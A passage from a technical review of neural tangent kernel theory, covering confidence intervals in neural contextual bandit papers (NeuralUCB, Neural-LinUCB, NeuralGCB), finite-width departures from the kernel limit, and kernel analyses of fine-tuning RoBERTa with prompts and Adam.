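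With the Bradley-Terry loss, linearised Laplace weights each comparison by $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))$, where $g$ is the fitted reward difference. The weight falls from 0.25 at $g=0$ to about 0.01 at $g=4.6$. Comparisons that the model fits very confidently therefore hardly reduce the variance, and longer training can increase the reported uncertainty even if the data don't change.

Fixed variances also don't depend on the size of the true function $h$. In the noiseless two-input example, an ensemble's average prediction misses the true value by $h(x)-0.4\,h(x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the training input. Multiplying $h$ by 10 makes this error ten times as large but leaves the three variances at 0.75, 0.76 and 1.68. An interval with guaranteed coverage needs a multiplier that accounts for the size of $h$.

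## Confidence intervals from neural bandit theory, from 2019

The variance formulas show where a very wide network lacks data, but a confidence interval also needs a multiplier of the standard deviation. Bandit research provided this multiplier, with a proof that covers networks trained on noisy rewards.

In a contextual bandit, an algorithm makes $T$ choices in sequence. In each round it receives $K$ possible actions, each described by an input vector $x$ called a context. It picks one and observes only that action's reward, which is $h(x)$ plus noise. A company choosing which advertisement to show each visitor faces this problem. The usual performance measure is regret, the total difference between the expected rewards of the best available actions and those of the chosen actions.

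An algorithm that always picks the highest prediction may never try an action that it underrates. An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm instead picks the action with the highest value of $U(x)=f(x)+\gamma\,u(x)$, where $u$ is an uncertainty estimate and $\gamma$ a multiplier. Suppose every true reward lies within $\gamma u(x)$ of its prediction. If $x$ is the chosen action and $x^\star$ the best one, then

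$$h(x^\star)\le U(x^\star)\le U(x)\le h(x)+2\gamma\,u(x),$$

so the loss in any round is at most $2\gamma u(x)$. The algorithm has either picked a good action or picked one with a wide interval, which the new observation will narrow. A pessimistic algorithm uses the lower end of the interval instead, but it relies on the same $\gamma$.

### NeuralUCB

Zhou, Li and Gu proved such a bound for a deep ReLU network in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2020, first circulated in 2019). Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, trains the network on all rewards seen so far, using squared loss and a penalty $\tfrac{m\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the starting weights. The starting weights come in pairs that cancel, so the output is zero before training. The uncertainty $u(x)$ is the elliptical one from the linear case, where the feature vector $z(x)$ is now the gradient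 of the output divided by $\sqrt m$, and the matrix $M_t$ is built from the $t$ contexts picked so far.

The proof begins with the NTK matrix $H$ of all $TK$ contexts the algorithm may have to evaluate, including those it never picks, and assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ is at least some $\lambda_0>0$.

Positive definiteness again makes the true reward linear on those contexts, so $h(x_i)=z_0(x_i)^\top w^*$, where $z_0$ uses the gradient at the starting weights. At infinite width, the shortest such $w^*$ has length $\sqrt{h^\top H^{-1}h}$. In a finite network, the kernel matrix at the start differs from $H$, and the proof requires enough width to keep the difference within $\lambda_0/2$. The finite matrix is then at least $H/2$, so its inverse is at most $2H^{-1}$, and $\|w^*\|\le\sqrt{2\,h^\top H^{-1}h}$ with high probability. To keep the matrix difference within $\lambda_0/2$,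 the proof requires each entry to be accurate to within $\lambda_0/(2TK)$. The available error bound shrinks only as $m^{-1/4}$, so the width must be of order $T^4K^4L^6/\lambda_0^4$, up to logarithms, for a network with $L$ layers.

As in the linear case, the user must supply a bound $S$ on the length of $w^*$. If $h$ has a finite RKHS norm under the NTK, then $\sqrt{h^\top H^{-1}h}$ never exceeds that norm, so one value of $S$ works for a list of any length.

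Next, Zhou and colleagues apply the linear bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, using the gradients at the starting weights as features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $w^*$ lies in an ellipsoid around $\hat w$, the ridge estimate with those features. The ellipsoid's radius is the same as in the linear case, with the noise level written $\nu$ instead of $R$. The bound applies even though the algorithm's choices depend on earlier rewards, because the gradients at the starting weights don't depend on any label.

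NeuralUCB predicts with the trained network rather than with $\hat w$, and computes $u$ from that network's current gradients rather than the starting ones. The current gradients depend on the labels, so the proof has to connect the trained network to its linearisation. Training moves the weights by at most $\tau=2\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$. Over that distance, a ReLU network's gradient changes by a relative amount of order $\tau^{1/3}$, and its output differs from the linearisation by order $\tau^{4/3}\sqrt m$, up to logarithms. Since $\tau$ is proportional to $m^{-1/2}$, both error bounds shrink as $m^{-1/6}$, so making them ten times smaller takes a network a million times as wide.

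### The radius, term by term

With these corrections, the multiplier is

$$\gamma_t=\sqrt{1+\epsilon_1}\left(\nu\sqrt{\log\frac{\det M_t}{\det\lambda I}+\epsilon_2+2\log\frac1\delta}+\sqrt\lambda\,S\right)+\epsilon_3+\epsilon_4 .$$

The table gives the size of each correction for fixed $\lambda$ and $L$, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column comes from setting each correction to 1.

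| Term | What it allows for | Size | Width at which it falls to about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon_1$ | Movement of the gradients that make up $M_t$ | $t^{7/6}m^{-1/6}$ | $t^{7}$ |
| $\epsilon_2$ | The effect of that movement on the determinant | $t^{5/3}m^{-1/6}$ | $t^{10}$ |
| $\epsilon_3$ | Stopping training after $J$ steps of size $\eta$ | $t^{3/2}(1-\eta m\lambda)^{J/2}$ | None: it needs more steps |
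| $\epsilon_4$ | The gap between the trained weights and the ridge estimate | $t^{19/6}m^{-1/6}$ | $t^{19}$ |

Zhou and colleagues state a width of order $T^7L^{21}/\lambda^7$, up to logarithms, for the lemma that places $w^*$ in the ellipsoid. This width keeps $\epsilon_1$ bounded but leaves $\epsilon_4$ very large. Their main theorem requires only a width polynomial in $T$, $K$, $L$, $1/\lambda$, $1/\lambda_0$ and a few other quantities, without giving the powers. With 10,000 rounds, $t^7$ is $10^{28}$ and $t^{19}$ is $10^{76}$. These widths are sufficient, but Zhou and colleagues think their condition is probably not tight.

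At infinite width and after full training, the corrections vanish and the linear radius remains. Its noise term depends on how many different directions the data cover. Zhou and colleagues measure this with the effective dimension,

$$\tilde d=\frac{\log\det(I+H/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)} .$$

With $T=10{,}000$, $K=4$, $\lambda=1$ and kernel values of 1 on the diagonal, $\tilde d$ would be about 1 if all contexts had nearly the same gradient, and about 2,600 if all the gradients were perpendicular. In the perpendicular case, the noise term alone would be about 83 after 10,000 observations with $\nu=1$, so the interval would be too wide to narrow down a reward between 0 and 1.

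Summing the bound $2\gamma_t u(x)$ over all rounds gives a regret of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, if $S$ is no larger than about $\sqrt{\tilde d}$. With the same $T$, $K$ and $\lambda$, and with $\nu=S=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and no optimisation error, the theorem's bound is about 6,700 at $\tilde d=1$ and 10,700 at $\tilde d=2$. The second bound is uninformative, because regret can't exceed 10,000 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

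### Exploring only the last layer

A matrix with one row and column per weight is too large for most networks. In *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) proposed Neural-LinUCB, which applies the elliptical formula only to the last-layer embedding $e(x)$. Gradient descent updates the hidden layers periodically, and ridge regression updates the last-layer weights after every round. In their experiments, Neural-LinUCB took 783 seconds to run 15,000 rounds on the Statlog dataset, compared with 19,028 seconds for NeuralUCB.

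The embedding generally can't represent the true reward exactly. Xu and colleagues split the reward on the listed contexts into a part that is linear in the current embedding and a remainder:

$$h(x)=a^{*\top}e_{t-1}(x)+\zeta(x),\qquad \zeta(x)=a_0^\top J_0(x)\,(w^*-w_0).$$

Here $a^*$ is the target for the last-layer weights, $a_0$ is their random starting value, $w_0$ is the starting value of the hidden weights, and $J_0(x)$ is the derivative of the embedding with respect to the hidden weights at $w_0$. A change in the hidden layers would have to supply the remainder. Such a $w^*$ exists because the NTK matrix is positive definite, and its distance from $w_0$ is at most $\|h-f\|_{H^{-1}}/\sqrt m$, where $h-f$ lists the gaps between the true rewards and the network's outputs.

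Repeating the ridge calculation with this reward gives

$$\hat a_t-a^*=M_t^{-1}\Big(\sum_s e_s\xi_s-\lambda a^*\Big)+M_t^{-1}\sum_s e_s\,\zeta(x_s),$$

where $\xi_s$ is the noise, $e_s$ is the embedding used in round $s$, and $M_t$ sums the outer products of these embeddings plus $\lambda I$. The usual bound controls the noise and the penalty. The last term is the bias from representation learning, and the paper's confidence lemma subtracts it before applying the bound. The estimate $\hat a_t$ is therefore close to $a^*$ plus the bias, with the radius

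$$\alpha_t=\nu\sqrt{2\Big(d\log\big(1+t\log(HK)/\lambda\big)+\log\tfrac1\delta\Big)}+\sqrt\lambda\,B ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding, $B$ bounds $\|a^*\|$ and $H$ is here the number of rounds between updates of the hidden layers. Nothing in $\alpha_t$ allows for the bias, so $\hat a_t^\top e(x)\pm\alpha_tu(x)$ isn't a proven confidence interval for $h(x)$.

More data may not shrink the bias. Suppose the embedding is a single number that equals 1 for 99 training inputs, each with $\zeta=0.5$. With $\lambda=1$, the bias in the weight is 0.495 and the elliptical uncertainty is 0.1. With 9,999 such inputs, the bias is still about 0.5, but the uncertainty falls to 0.01. At a new input with the same embedding and $\zeta=-0.5$, the prediction is then off by about 1.

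The analysis assumes that the NTK matrix is positive definite and that each context has length 1, with its second half repeating the first so that the embedding starts at zero. It also assumes that the derivative $J_0$ changes by at most $\ell\|x-x'\|$ between two contexts. Xu and colleagues then obtain a regret bound with two terms. The first grows as $\sqrt T$, as in the linear case, and the second is proportional to $\ell\,T\,m^{-1/6}\|h-f\|_{H^{-1}}$. They treat $\ell$ and the norm as constants, so a width of $m = T^3$ reduces the second term to order $\sqrt T$ too.

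Treating $\ell$ as a constant is hard to justify. The proof of the decomposition works for any values of $\zeta$, for example 1 at one context and $-1$ at another. It obtains these values by moving the hidden weights a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$, so the derivatives at those two contexts must differ by order $\sqrt m$, and $\ell$ must grow at least that fast. The second part of the regret bound then grows as $m^{1/3}$ instead of shrinking, unless $\|h-f\|_{H^{-1}}$ shrinks fast enough to offset this. A network that already fits the true rewards closely on every context would reduce the bias, but extra width doesn't guarantee such a fit.

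### A shorter interval for smoother networks

*Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) used the full gradient again and extended the theory to activations of the form $\max(0,t)^s$. Setting $s=1$ gives the ReLU, and larger $s$ gives smoother functions.

They first compare the trained network with kernel ridge regression using the exact infinite-width NTK. For any given input, the two predictions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ over the starting weights, if the width exceeds a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\lambda_0$, the number of examples and a few other quantities. The theorem again omits the polynomial's exponents. For the kernel at the start of training, however, the width needed to keep the error in an entry below $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$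 in the result that Zhou and colleagues used. Halving that error therefore takes about 4 times the width instead of 16.

Adding the known error of kernel regression gives an interval for the true reward,

$$|h(x)-f(x)|\le \frac{C\,t}{\lambda m}+\beta_t\,u(x),$$

$$\beta_t=S+2\nu\sqrt{\log\tfrac1\delta}+C'\,t\,(1-\eta\lambda)^{J/2}\sqrt{t/\lambda}+C''\sqrt{\frac{t^3}{\lambda m}},$$

where $S$ is the RKHS norm of $h$ and the constants depend on the depth and on $s$. The term $S$ is correct for $\lambda\le1$; for larger values it should be $\sqrt\lambda\,S$, as in the linear bound. With no data, for instance, the ridge prediction is zero, and the error can reach $S\|z(x)\|$, which equals $\sqrt\lambda\,S\,u(x)$.

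Unlike the radius in NeuralUCB, $\beta_t$ contains no determinant and so doesn't grow with the number of directions in the data. This is possible because Salgia and colleagues assume that the training inputs are independent of the noise. The noise part of the ridge error at $x$ is then a sum $\sum_i c_i\xi_i$ with fixed weights $c_i=z(x)^\top M_t^{-1}z(x_i)$, and

$$\sum_i c_i^2=z(x)^\top M_t^{-1}(M_t-\lambda I)M_t^{-1}z(x)\le u(x)^2 .$$

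The noise therefore contributes an error of order $\nu u(x)$, regardless of the number of features. A bandit that picks its inputs in response to earlier rewards breaks the independence. To limit the resulting dependence, the paper's algorithm, NeuralGCB, sorts its observations into about $\log_2 T$ groups by uncertainty and trains a separate network on each.

The shorter interval also rescues the regret bound. For ReLU networks on inputs with $d$ coordinates, the best known bound on the log-determinant grows as $T^{(d-1)/d}$, up to logarithms. Salgia and colleagues point out that NeuralUCB's regret bound then generally grows faster than $T$ when $d>1$, unless the contexts are special in some way. NeuralGCB's bound grows as

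$$T^{(2d+2s-3)/(2d+4s-4)}$$

up to logarithms. With $d=10$, the power is 0.95 for the ReLU and 0.875 for $s=2$, and it approaches 0.5 as $s$ increases.

### One input or all inputs at once

A pointwise bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ for an input chosen in advance, while a uniform bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ for all inputs at once. An optimiser needs a uniform bound because it chooses its input based on the predictions.

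In a linear model with 100 perpendicular features, each observed many times with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the error at any one input fixed in advance stays within $1.96\,u(x)$ about 95% of the time. But the largest ratio of error to $u$ over all inputs equals the length of a random vector with 100 standard normal coordinates, which is about 10. An optimiser searching over all inputs can therefore find an error about five times the pointwise limit. To cover all inputs at once with 95% probability, the multiplier has to be 11.2.

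For a finite list of $N$ inputs, a pointwise bound becomes uniform if each input gets a failure probability of $\delta/N$. With independent data, $\nu=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the noise part of the multiplier is then $\sqrt{2\log(2N/\delta)}$:

| Inputs covered at once | Noise multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.9 |
| Every text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 152 |

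The multiplier grows very slowly, so the cost is small for a list of candidates and large for the set of all possible texts.

NeuralUCB's ellipsoid is uniform in a stronger sense, because it bounds the error in the weights and so covers every direction in feature space at once. But the true reward equals $z_0(x)^\top w^*$ only on the $TK$ listed contexts, so the guarantee applies only to them. If the list is extended to $N$ inputs, the width required by the linearity lemma grows as $N^4$, even if $\lambda_0$ stays the same. A million inputs would need a width of order $10^{24}$. Near-duplicates on a longer list would also lower $\lambda_0$.

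Salgia and colleagues state their interval for any $x$ on the unit sphere, but the example with 100 features shows that it cannot hold for all such $x$ at once, because its multiplier contains neither the number of inputs nor the number of features. The proof in their appendix covers only the $TK$ contexts, since it uses the linearity lemma of Zhou and colleagues. The finite-width errors in the proof shrink as $m^{-1/6}$, more slowly than the $1/m$ and $1/\sqrt m$ in the theorem.

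The probability in these theorems also includes the random starting weights, and the kernel approximations hold for contexts that don't depend on those weights. A bandit's environment normally supplies contexts independently of the network. But a policy trained against a network produces inputs that depend on both the network's starting weights and the noise in its labels.

### The multipliers in the experiments

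The experiments used much narrower networks than the theorems require, and most used a constant in place of the proved radius.

| Study | Width | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, synthetic rewards | 20 | Best of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 |
| Zhou and colleagues, real datasets | 100 | Tuned, with only the diagonal of $M_t$ |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Salgia and colleagues | 20 to 80 | Each algorithm's prescribed value, with $S$ set to 1 or 4 |

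Zhou and colleagues used noise with standard deviation 1 in their synthetic experiments. For 95% confidence, the terms $\nu\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$ and $\sqrt\lambda\,S$ then add up to at least 3.45, because the theorem requires $\sqrt\lambda\,S\ge1$. Of the four values they tried, only 10 exceeds 3.45, even before allowing for the determinant or the finite width.

The gap is larger for Xu and colleagues. With $\nu=1/2$, which is large enough for any reward between 0 and 1, and $\delta=0.05$, the noise term in $\alpha_t$ reaches about 7 by the last round on Statlog if the embedding has 9 coordinates, one per attribute. That is more than 300 times the value of 0.02 used in the experiments.

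The prescribed formula doesn't close the gap either. The finite-width term in the interval of Salgia and colleagues is $C''\sqrt{t^3/(\lambda m)}$. At $t=2{,}000$, $m=20$ and the largest penalty they tried, $\lambda=0.5$, this term is about 28,000 times $C''$, a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

NeuralUCB still had lower regret than most of the competing methods. It did better than the version closest to the theory, which uses the gradients at the starting weights as fixed features in a ridge regression. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that a trained network predicts rewards better than a fixed NTK feature map. If so, some of NeuralUCB's success comes from changes in the features, which its proof treats as an error to bound.

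In *Empirical Analysis of Representation Learning and Exploration in Neural Kernel Bandits*, Lisicki, Afkanpour and Taylor (2021) computed the infinite-width kernels exactly to avoid finite-width error. They compared the NNGP posterior, the ordinary deep ensemble, an ensemble with a ridge term (which they call the randomised prior), and the NTK posterior of He and colleagues. They used the variance from each in two policies, UCB and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each action from its predicted distribution and picks the action with the highest draw.

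The main test was a modified Wheel Bandit. One setting controls how rare the high-reward region is, and another controls how badly a random network distorts the inputs. The score was the share of correct choices among contexts in the high-reward region. The NTK posterior did best on average, and its lead was clearest on harder versions with Thompson sampling. The NNGP posterior often beat the randomised prior, and the deep ensemble came last. Every method failed when the region was rarest. In preliminary tests on real datasets that need little exploration, the randomised prior did best.

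Lisicki and colleagues suggest that a proper Bayesian posterior may be an advantage. Another possible explanation is that the methods' variances differed in size while all methods shared one exploration setting. With their regulariser of 0.2, the earlier example with one training and one test input gives variances of 1.71 for the NTK posterior, 0.79 for the NNGP posterior, 0.77 for the randomised prior and 0.76 for the deep ensemble. These variances follow the same order as the ranking, although the last three are very close. Tuning the multiplier separately for each method would help distinguish these explanations.

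The shared setting was also so small that UCB added only 0.22 standard deviations to each prediction. Even if the Gaussian model were exactly right, this upper bound would exceed the true reward only 59% of the time. With the same setting, Thompson sampling drew its rewards with a spread of 0.71 standard deviations, so the comparison between the two policies partly reflects how much each one explored.

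### Low regret without coverage

The main results of all four papers concern regret, reward, accuracy or running time, not how often the intervals contain the true reward. Valid intervals that are narrow at the chosen actions imply low regret, but an algorithm can also have low regret when its intervals are invalid. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and a network predicts 0.6 and 0.3, each with an interval of $\pm0.05$. Neither interval contains its action's true reward, so coverage is zero, but the algorithm picks the better action every time and has no regret.

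Tuning the multiplier to minimise regret makes coverage even less likely. A wide interval reduces a bandit's reward whenever it leads to a poor choice, so tuning tends to select the narrowest intervals that still produce enough exploration. On an easy problem, those intervals may have almost no width.

A bandit can tolerate this because it observes the reward of whatever it picks. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a lower reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. An optimiser that maximises the predictions of a model trained on a fixed dataset gets no such correction, so it can keep choosing the same overrated input.

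## How far finite networks and fine-tuned language models depart from the limit

In the bandit experiments, a trained network did better than ridge regression on the same network's gradients at initialization, which suggests that real networks benefit from leaving the kernel regime. A finite network can depart from the infinite-width theory in two ways. Its kernel at initialization varies randomly between networks with the same architecture, and the kernel then changes during training. At a fixed depth, increasing the width removes the randomness, but whether it also stops the kernel from changing during training depends on how the weights and the learning rate scale with width.

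### The kernel before training

In the two-layer ReLU network from the derivation of the NTK, with an input of length 1, each hidden unit contributes $\phi(t)^2+a^2\phi'(t)^2$ to the diagonal entry $\Theta_0(x,x)$, where $t$ and $a$ are independent standard normal variables. This contribution has mean 1 and variance 3, so the average over $m$ units has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3/m}$. That is 17% of the mean at width 100 and 2.7% at width 4,096.

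Depth compounds the randomness. In a deep ReLU network of width $n$ with the usual scaling, each layer multiplies the squared length of its input vector by a random factor whose size, relative to its mean, is

$$\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^n\phi(g_j)^2,$$

where the $g_j$ are independent standard normal variables. This factor has mean 1 and mean square $1+5/n$. The factors of different layers are independent, so after $d$ hidden layers their product has mean square $(1+5/n)^d$, or about $e^{5d/n}$. The product determines the last layer's part of $\Theta_0(x,x)$. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the whole entry follows the same law,

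$$\frac{\mathbb E[\Theta_0(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\Theta_0(x,x)]^2}\simeq e^{5d/n},$$

where $\simeq$ means equal up to constant factors that don't depend on depth or width. The table gives the exact values for the last layer's part.

| Width | Hidden layers | Standard deviation relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 7% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,140% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,210% |

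The infinite-width theory holds depth fixed as width grows, so the depth-to-width ratio $d/n$ goes to zero and the kernel's randomness disappears. If depth grows in proportion to width, the kernel stays random however wide the network becomes.

The average kernel stays much closer to the limit. In Hanin and Nica's formula, the mean of the diagonal entry doesn't depend on the width. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) developed a general method for calculating finite-width corrections and also found none on the diagonal for the ReLU. For arbitrary inputs, their first-order corrections agreed with the statistics of randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

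Hanin and Nica also calculated how far the diagonal entry moves in the first training step, for squared loss and a single example. With $n_0$ input coordinates, the average change per unit of learning rate, relative to the entry itself, is of order

$$\frac{d^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5d/n}.$$

At a fixed depth, this shrinks as $1/n$, the rate Lee and colleagues measured over whole training runs. Doubling the depth at least quadruples it. Hanin and Nica conjecture that networks with a small but nonzero $d/n$ can train stably and still learn some features.

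These theorems cover fully connected ReLU networks with random weights. Hanin and Nica leave residual networks, the design that transformers use, to future work. The initial randomness matters less for fine-tuning, because a developer can compute the kernel of the particular pretrained model. The linear confidence bound requires only that features stay fixed during training, so it doesn't need the infinite-width kernel.

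### Lazy training without width

A model with a single parameter can be in the kernel regime. Let $f(w)=\alpha(e^w-1)$, start at $w=0$, and train the output to equal 1. The kernel is the squared derivative, $\alpha^2e^{2w}$. At the end of training $e^w=1+1/\alpha$, so the kernel has grown by a factor of $(1+1/\alpha)^2$. That factor is 4 for $\alpha=1$, 1.21 for $\alpha=10$ and 1.02 for $\alpha=100$. When $\alpha$ is large, a small change in $w$ is enough to fit the label, and the function is almost linear over that change.

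*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2019) argued that this effect, called lazy training, isn't limited to infinitely wide networks. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai and colleagues, 2025) reports that convolutional networks in the 2019 paper's experiments performed worse as they became lazier. Laziness therefore can't explain why such networks do well in practice.

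Widening a network makes its training lazy only under some scalings. The earlier comparison of the factors $1/\sqrt m$ and $1/m$ in the two-layer network extends to any factor $m^{-c}$. With a learning rate of order $m^{2c-1}$, the output changes by order 1 and each weight moves by order $m^{c-1}$.

| $c$ | Learning rate | Weight movement at $m=10^4$ | Weight movement at $m=10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
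| 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 3/4 | $\sqrt m$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | $m$ | 1 | 1 |

For $1/2 \le c < 1$, the weights of a wide enough network barely move and the kernel stays fixed. At $c=1$, the hidden units keep learning at every width. *Tensor Programs IV* (Yang and Hu, 2021) showed that in deeper networks too, the scaling determines whether an infinitely wide network learns features or follows a fixed kernel. According to *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022), the limiting kernel stays constant only under parameterisations that practitioners rarely use.

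The learning rate also matters within a single scaling. In the experiments of *Is deeper better?* (2020), test error approached that of the corresponding NTK when the learning rate was small enough, while larger rates produced feature learning. A network with one hidden layer did worse than one with seven at small learning rates, but better when each used its best rate. Tuning the learning rate for accuracy may therefore unintentionally take a network out of the kernel regime. According to the paper, this could happen even at infinite width.

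### Measurements on trained networks

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found that, in realistic settings, a network's error falls with a significantly better exponent as the dataset size $N$ grows than the error of regression with either its empirical NTK at the start of training or the infinite-width NTK. The network therefore gains more from extra data. If its error fell as $N^{-1/2}$ and the kernel's as $N^{-1/4}$, for example, 16 times as much data would divide the network's error by 4 and the kernel's by only 2. Using the empirical NTK of a network already trained on a fixed number of examples didn't close the gap. Vyas and colleagues also found that the empirical NTK keeps changing through most of training, whereas earlier work had suggested that it settles after a few epochs (passes through the data).

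*Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) points to one reason the kernel learns more slowly. For inputs on a sphere, the NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between two inputs, so it treats every direction alike. In 100 dimensions there are 171,700 cubic terms, and the kernel does not favor any coordinate, even if the target depends on only that one. A network that learns features can find the relevant direction and concentrate on it.

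An interval built from the starting kernel would therefore describe a network that learns more slowly than the trained one. It may be too wide where the trained network has found a useful feature, and it would not show where the network has found a misleading one. The starting kernel still carries some information about the trained network. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) found that the match between a task's labels and the starting kernel ranks tasks well by how hard they are to learn.

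In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tracked the kernel of a small network, with 512 hidden units, as it learned addition modulo 29. Such networks are known to solve this task using sines and cosines of the two inputs and of their sum. One block of 56 leading eigenvectors overlapped with the features of the separate inputs even before training. A second block had little overlap with the features of the sum at first, but the overlap rose as the network went from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. It reached 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random vectors. Lin states that none of the paper's trained models, including the language model Gemma-3-270M, is in the lazy regime.

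### A direct test at width 10,000

Liu and colleagues tested the equivalence between trained networks and kernel regression on data that should have suited it. They drew 1,000 inputs with 15 coordinates, scaled them to length 1, and generated the labels from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. They used two thirds of the data for training. The networks had 10,000 units per hidden layer. They trained them by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.002, using 3,000 epochs for networks with one hidden layer and 6,000 for those with two. The table gives the root mean squared test error, averaged over 50 repetitions. The NTK row uses the version of the kernel that generated the data and its two-layer counterpart.

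| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Regression with the NTK | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Regression with the NNGP kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 |

Even regression with a Laplacian kernel, which has no connection to neural networks, had a lower error (0.104) than the trained networks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence doesn't hold well in practice.

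A single trained network keeps the remainder of its random starting function, which would cause some gap even at infinite width, but not one large enough to explain the result. The labels came from a Gaussian process with the NTK as its covariance, so the error of 0.063 is the NTK posterior's standard deviation. The ordering that He and colleagues proved implies that the remainder's variance can't exceed the NTK posterior's, so a fully trained, infinitely wide network with matching starting weights would have an error of at most $\sqrt2\times0.063=0.089$. The network with one hidden layer had an error more than twice as large.

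The networks may have left the kernel regime, or they may not have finished training, since errors along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues shrink very slowly. Comparing each network with its own linearisation after the same number of training steps would help distinguish these explanations.

Liu and colleagues also treat the success of the NNGP kernel as evidence against the theory, since that kernel describes untrained networks. This argument is weaker because regression with the NNGP kernel uses the labels and corresponds to training the last layer. The theory therefore allows the NNGP kernel and the neural tangent kernel to predict equally well.

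### Fine-tuning with a prompt

Fine-tuning is the theory's best case, because a pretrained model may need to change very little. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model that predicts missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, eight on single sentences and six on sentence pairs, with five random training sets at each of two sizes, 16 and 64 examples per class. A prompt turned each task into filling in a blank. To classify a review's sentiment, they added "It was" and a blank to the review and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

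They counted a run as kernel behaviour if it met three criteria:

- Regression with the pretrained model's kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The linearised model, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The average relative distance between the kernel's entries before and after fine-tuning was below 2.

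The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those showed kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The third threshold is loose for error bars, because every kernel entry could nearly triple and still pass, and the posterior variance far from the data would then nearly triple too.

The linearised model's accuracy varies between tasks. These results use 64 examples per class and Adam, the usual optimiser for language models.

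| Task | Before fine-tuning | Linearised | Fine-tuned | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI (as MNLI) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

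Malladi and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning approaches kernel behaviour as width grows, provided that an infinitely wide pretrained model, given the prompt, already solves the task before fine-tuning. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is then zero on every example, which leaves little for fine-tuning to correct.

This condition makes the prompt important, and the experiments partly support this. The kernel did badly on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type and the prompt was only a blank followed by a colon. It also did badly on sentiment tasks when Malladi and colleagues reduced the prompt to a bare blank. The entailment tasks fit the explanation less well. The kernel failed on MNLI and SNLI even though the pretrained model was already well above chance. It matched fine-tuning fairly well on QNLI and on RTE, a smaller entailment task, although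 the pretrained model was close to chance on both.

On AG News, where the task is to sort news by topic, the kernel matched fine-tuning with Adam, but fine-tuning didn't show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suspect that their search for the most accurate learning rate selected one too large, the same effect as in *Is deeper better?*.

### New heads and larger datasets

Reward models usually replace the word-prediction layer with a new output layer, or head. Malladi and colleagues also tested models with a new classification head. They trained the head alone before fine-tuning the whole model. This should favour kernel behaviour, because the head is already near a solution when full fine-tuning begins. In some experiments they also increased the training set to 512 examples per class. The table shows the advantage of fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent over kernel regression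 in percentage points, averaged over tasks. Scores are accuracy, except for two of the pair tasks, which use F1.

| Tasks and setup | 64 examples per class | 512 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, prompt | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Sentence pairs, prompt | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Single sentences, new head | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Sentence pairs, new head | 9.5 | 13.7 |

The new head makes the kernel a worse substitute for fine-tuning in every case. More data narrows the gap on single-sentence tasks but widens it on sentence-pair tasks, leaving the kernel 20 points behind fine-tuning on MNLI. A reward model also has to judge a response in relation to its prompt, so the pair tasks are probably the closer comparison.

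### The kernel that belongs to Adam

The NTK describes training by gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter by the recent size of its gradients. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam behaves approximately like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Malladi and colleagues showed that the corresponding kernel is

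$$k(x,x')=\nabla f(x)^\top\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla f(x')\big).$$

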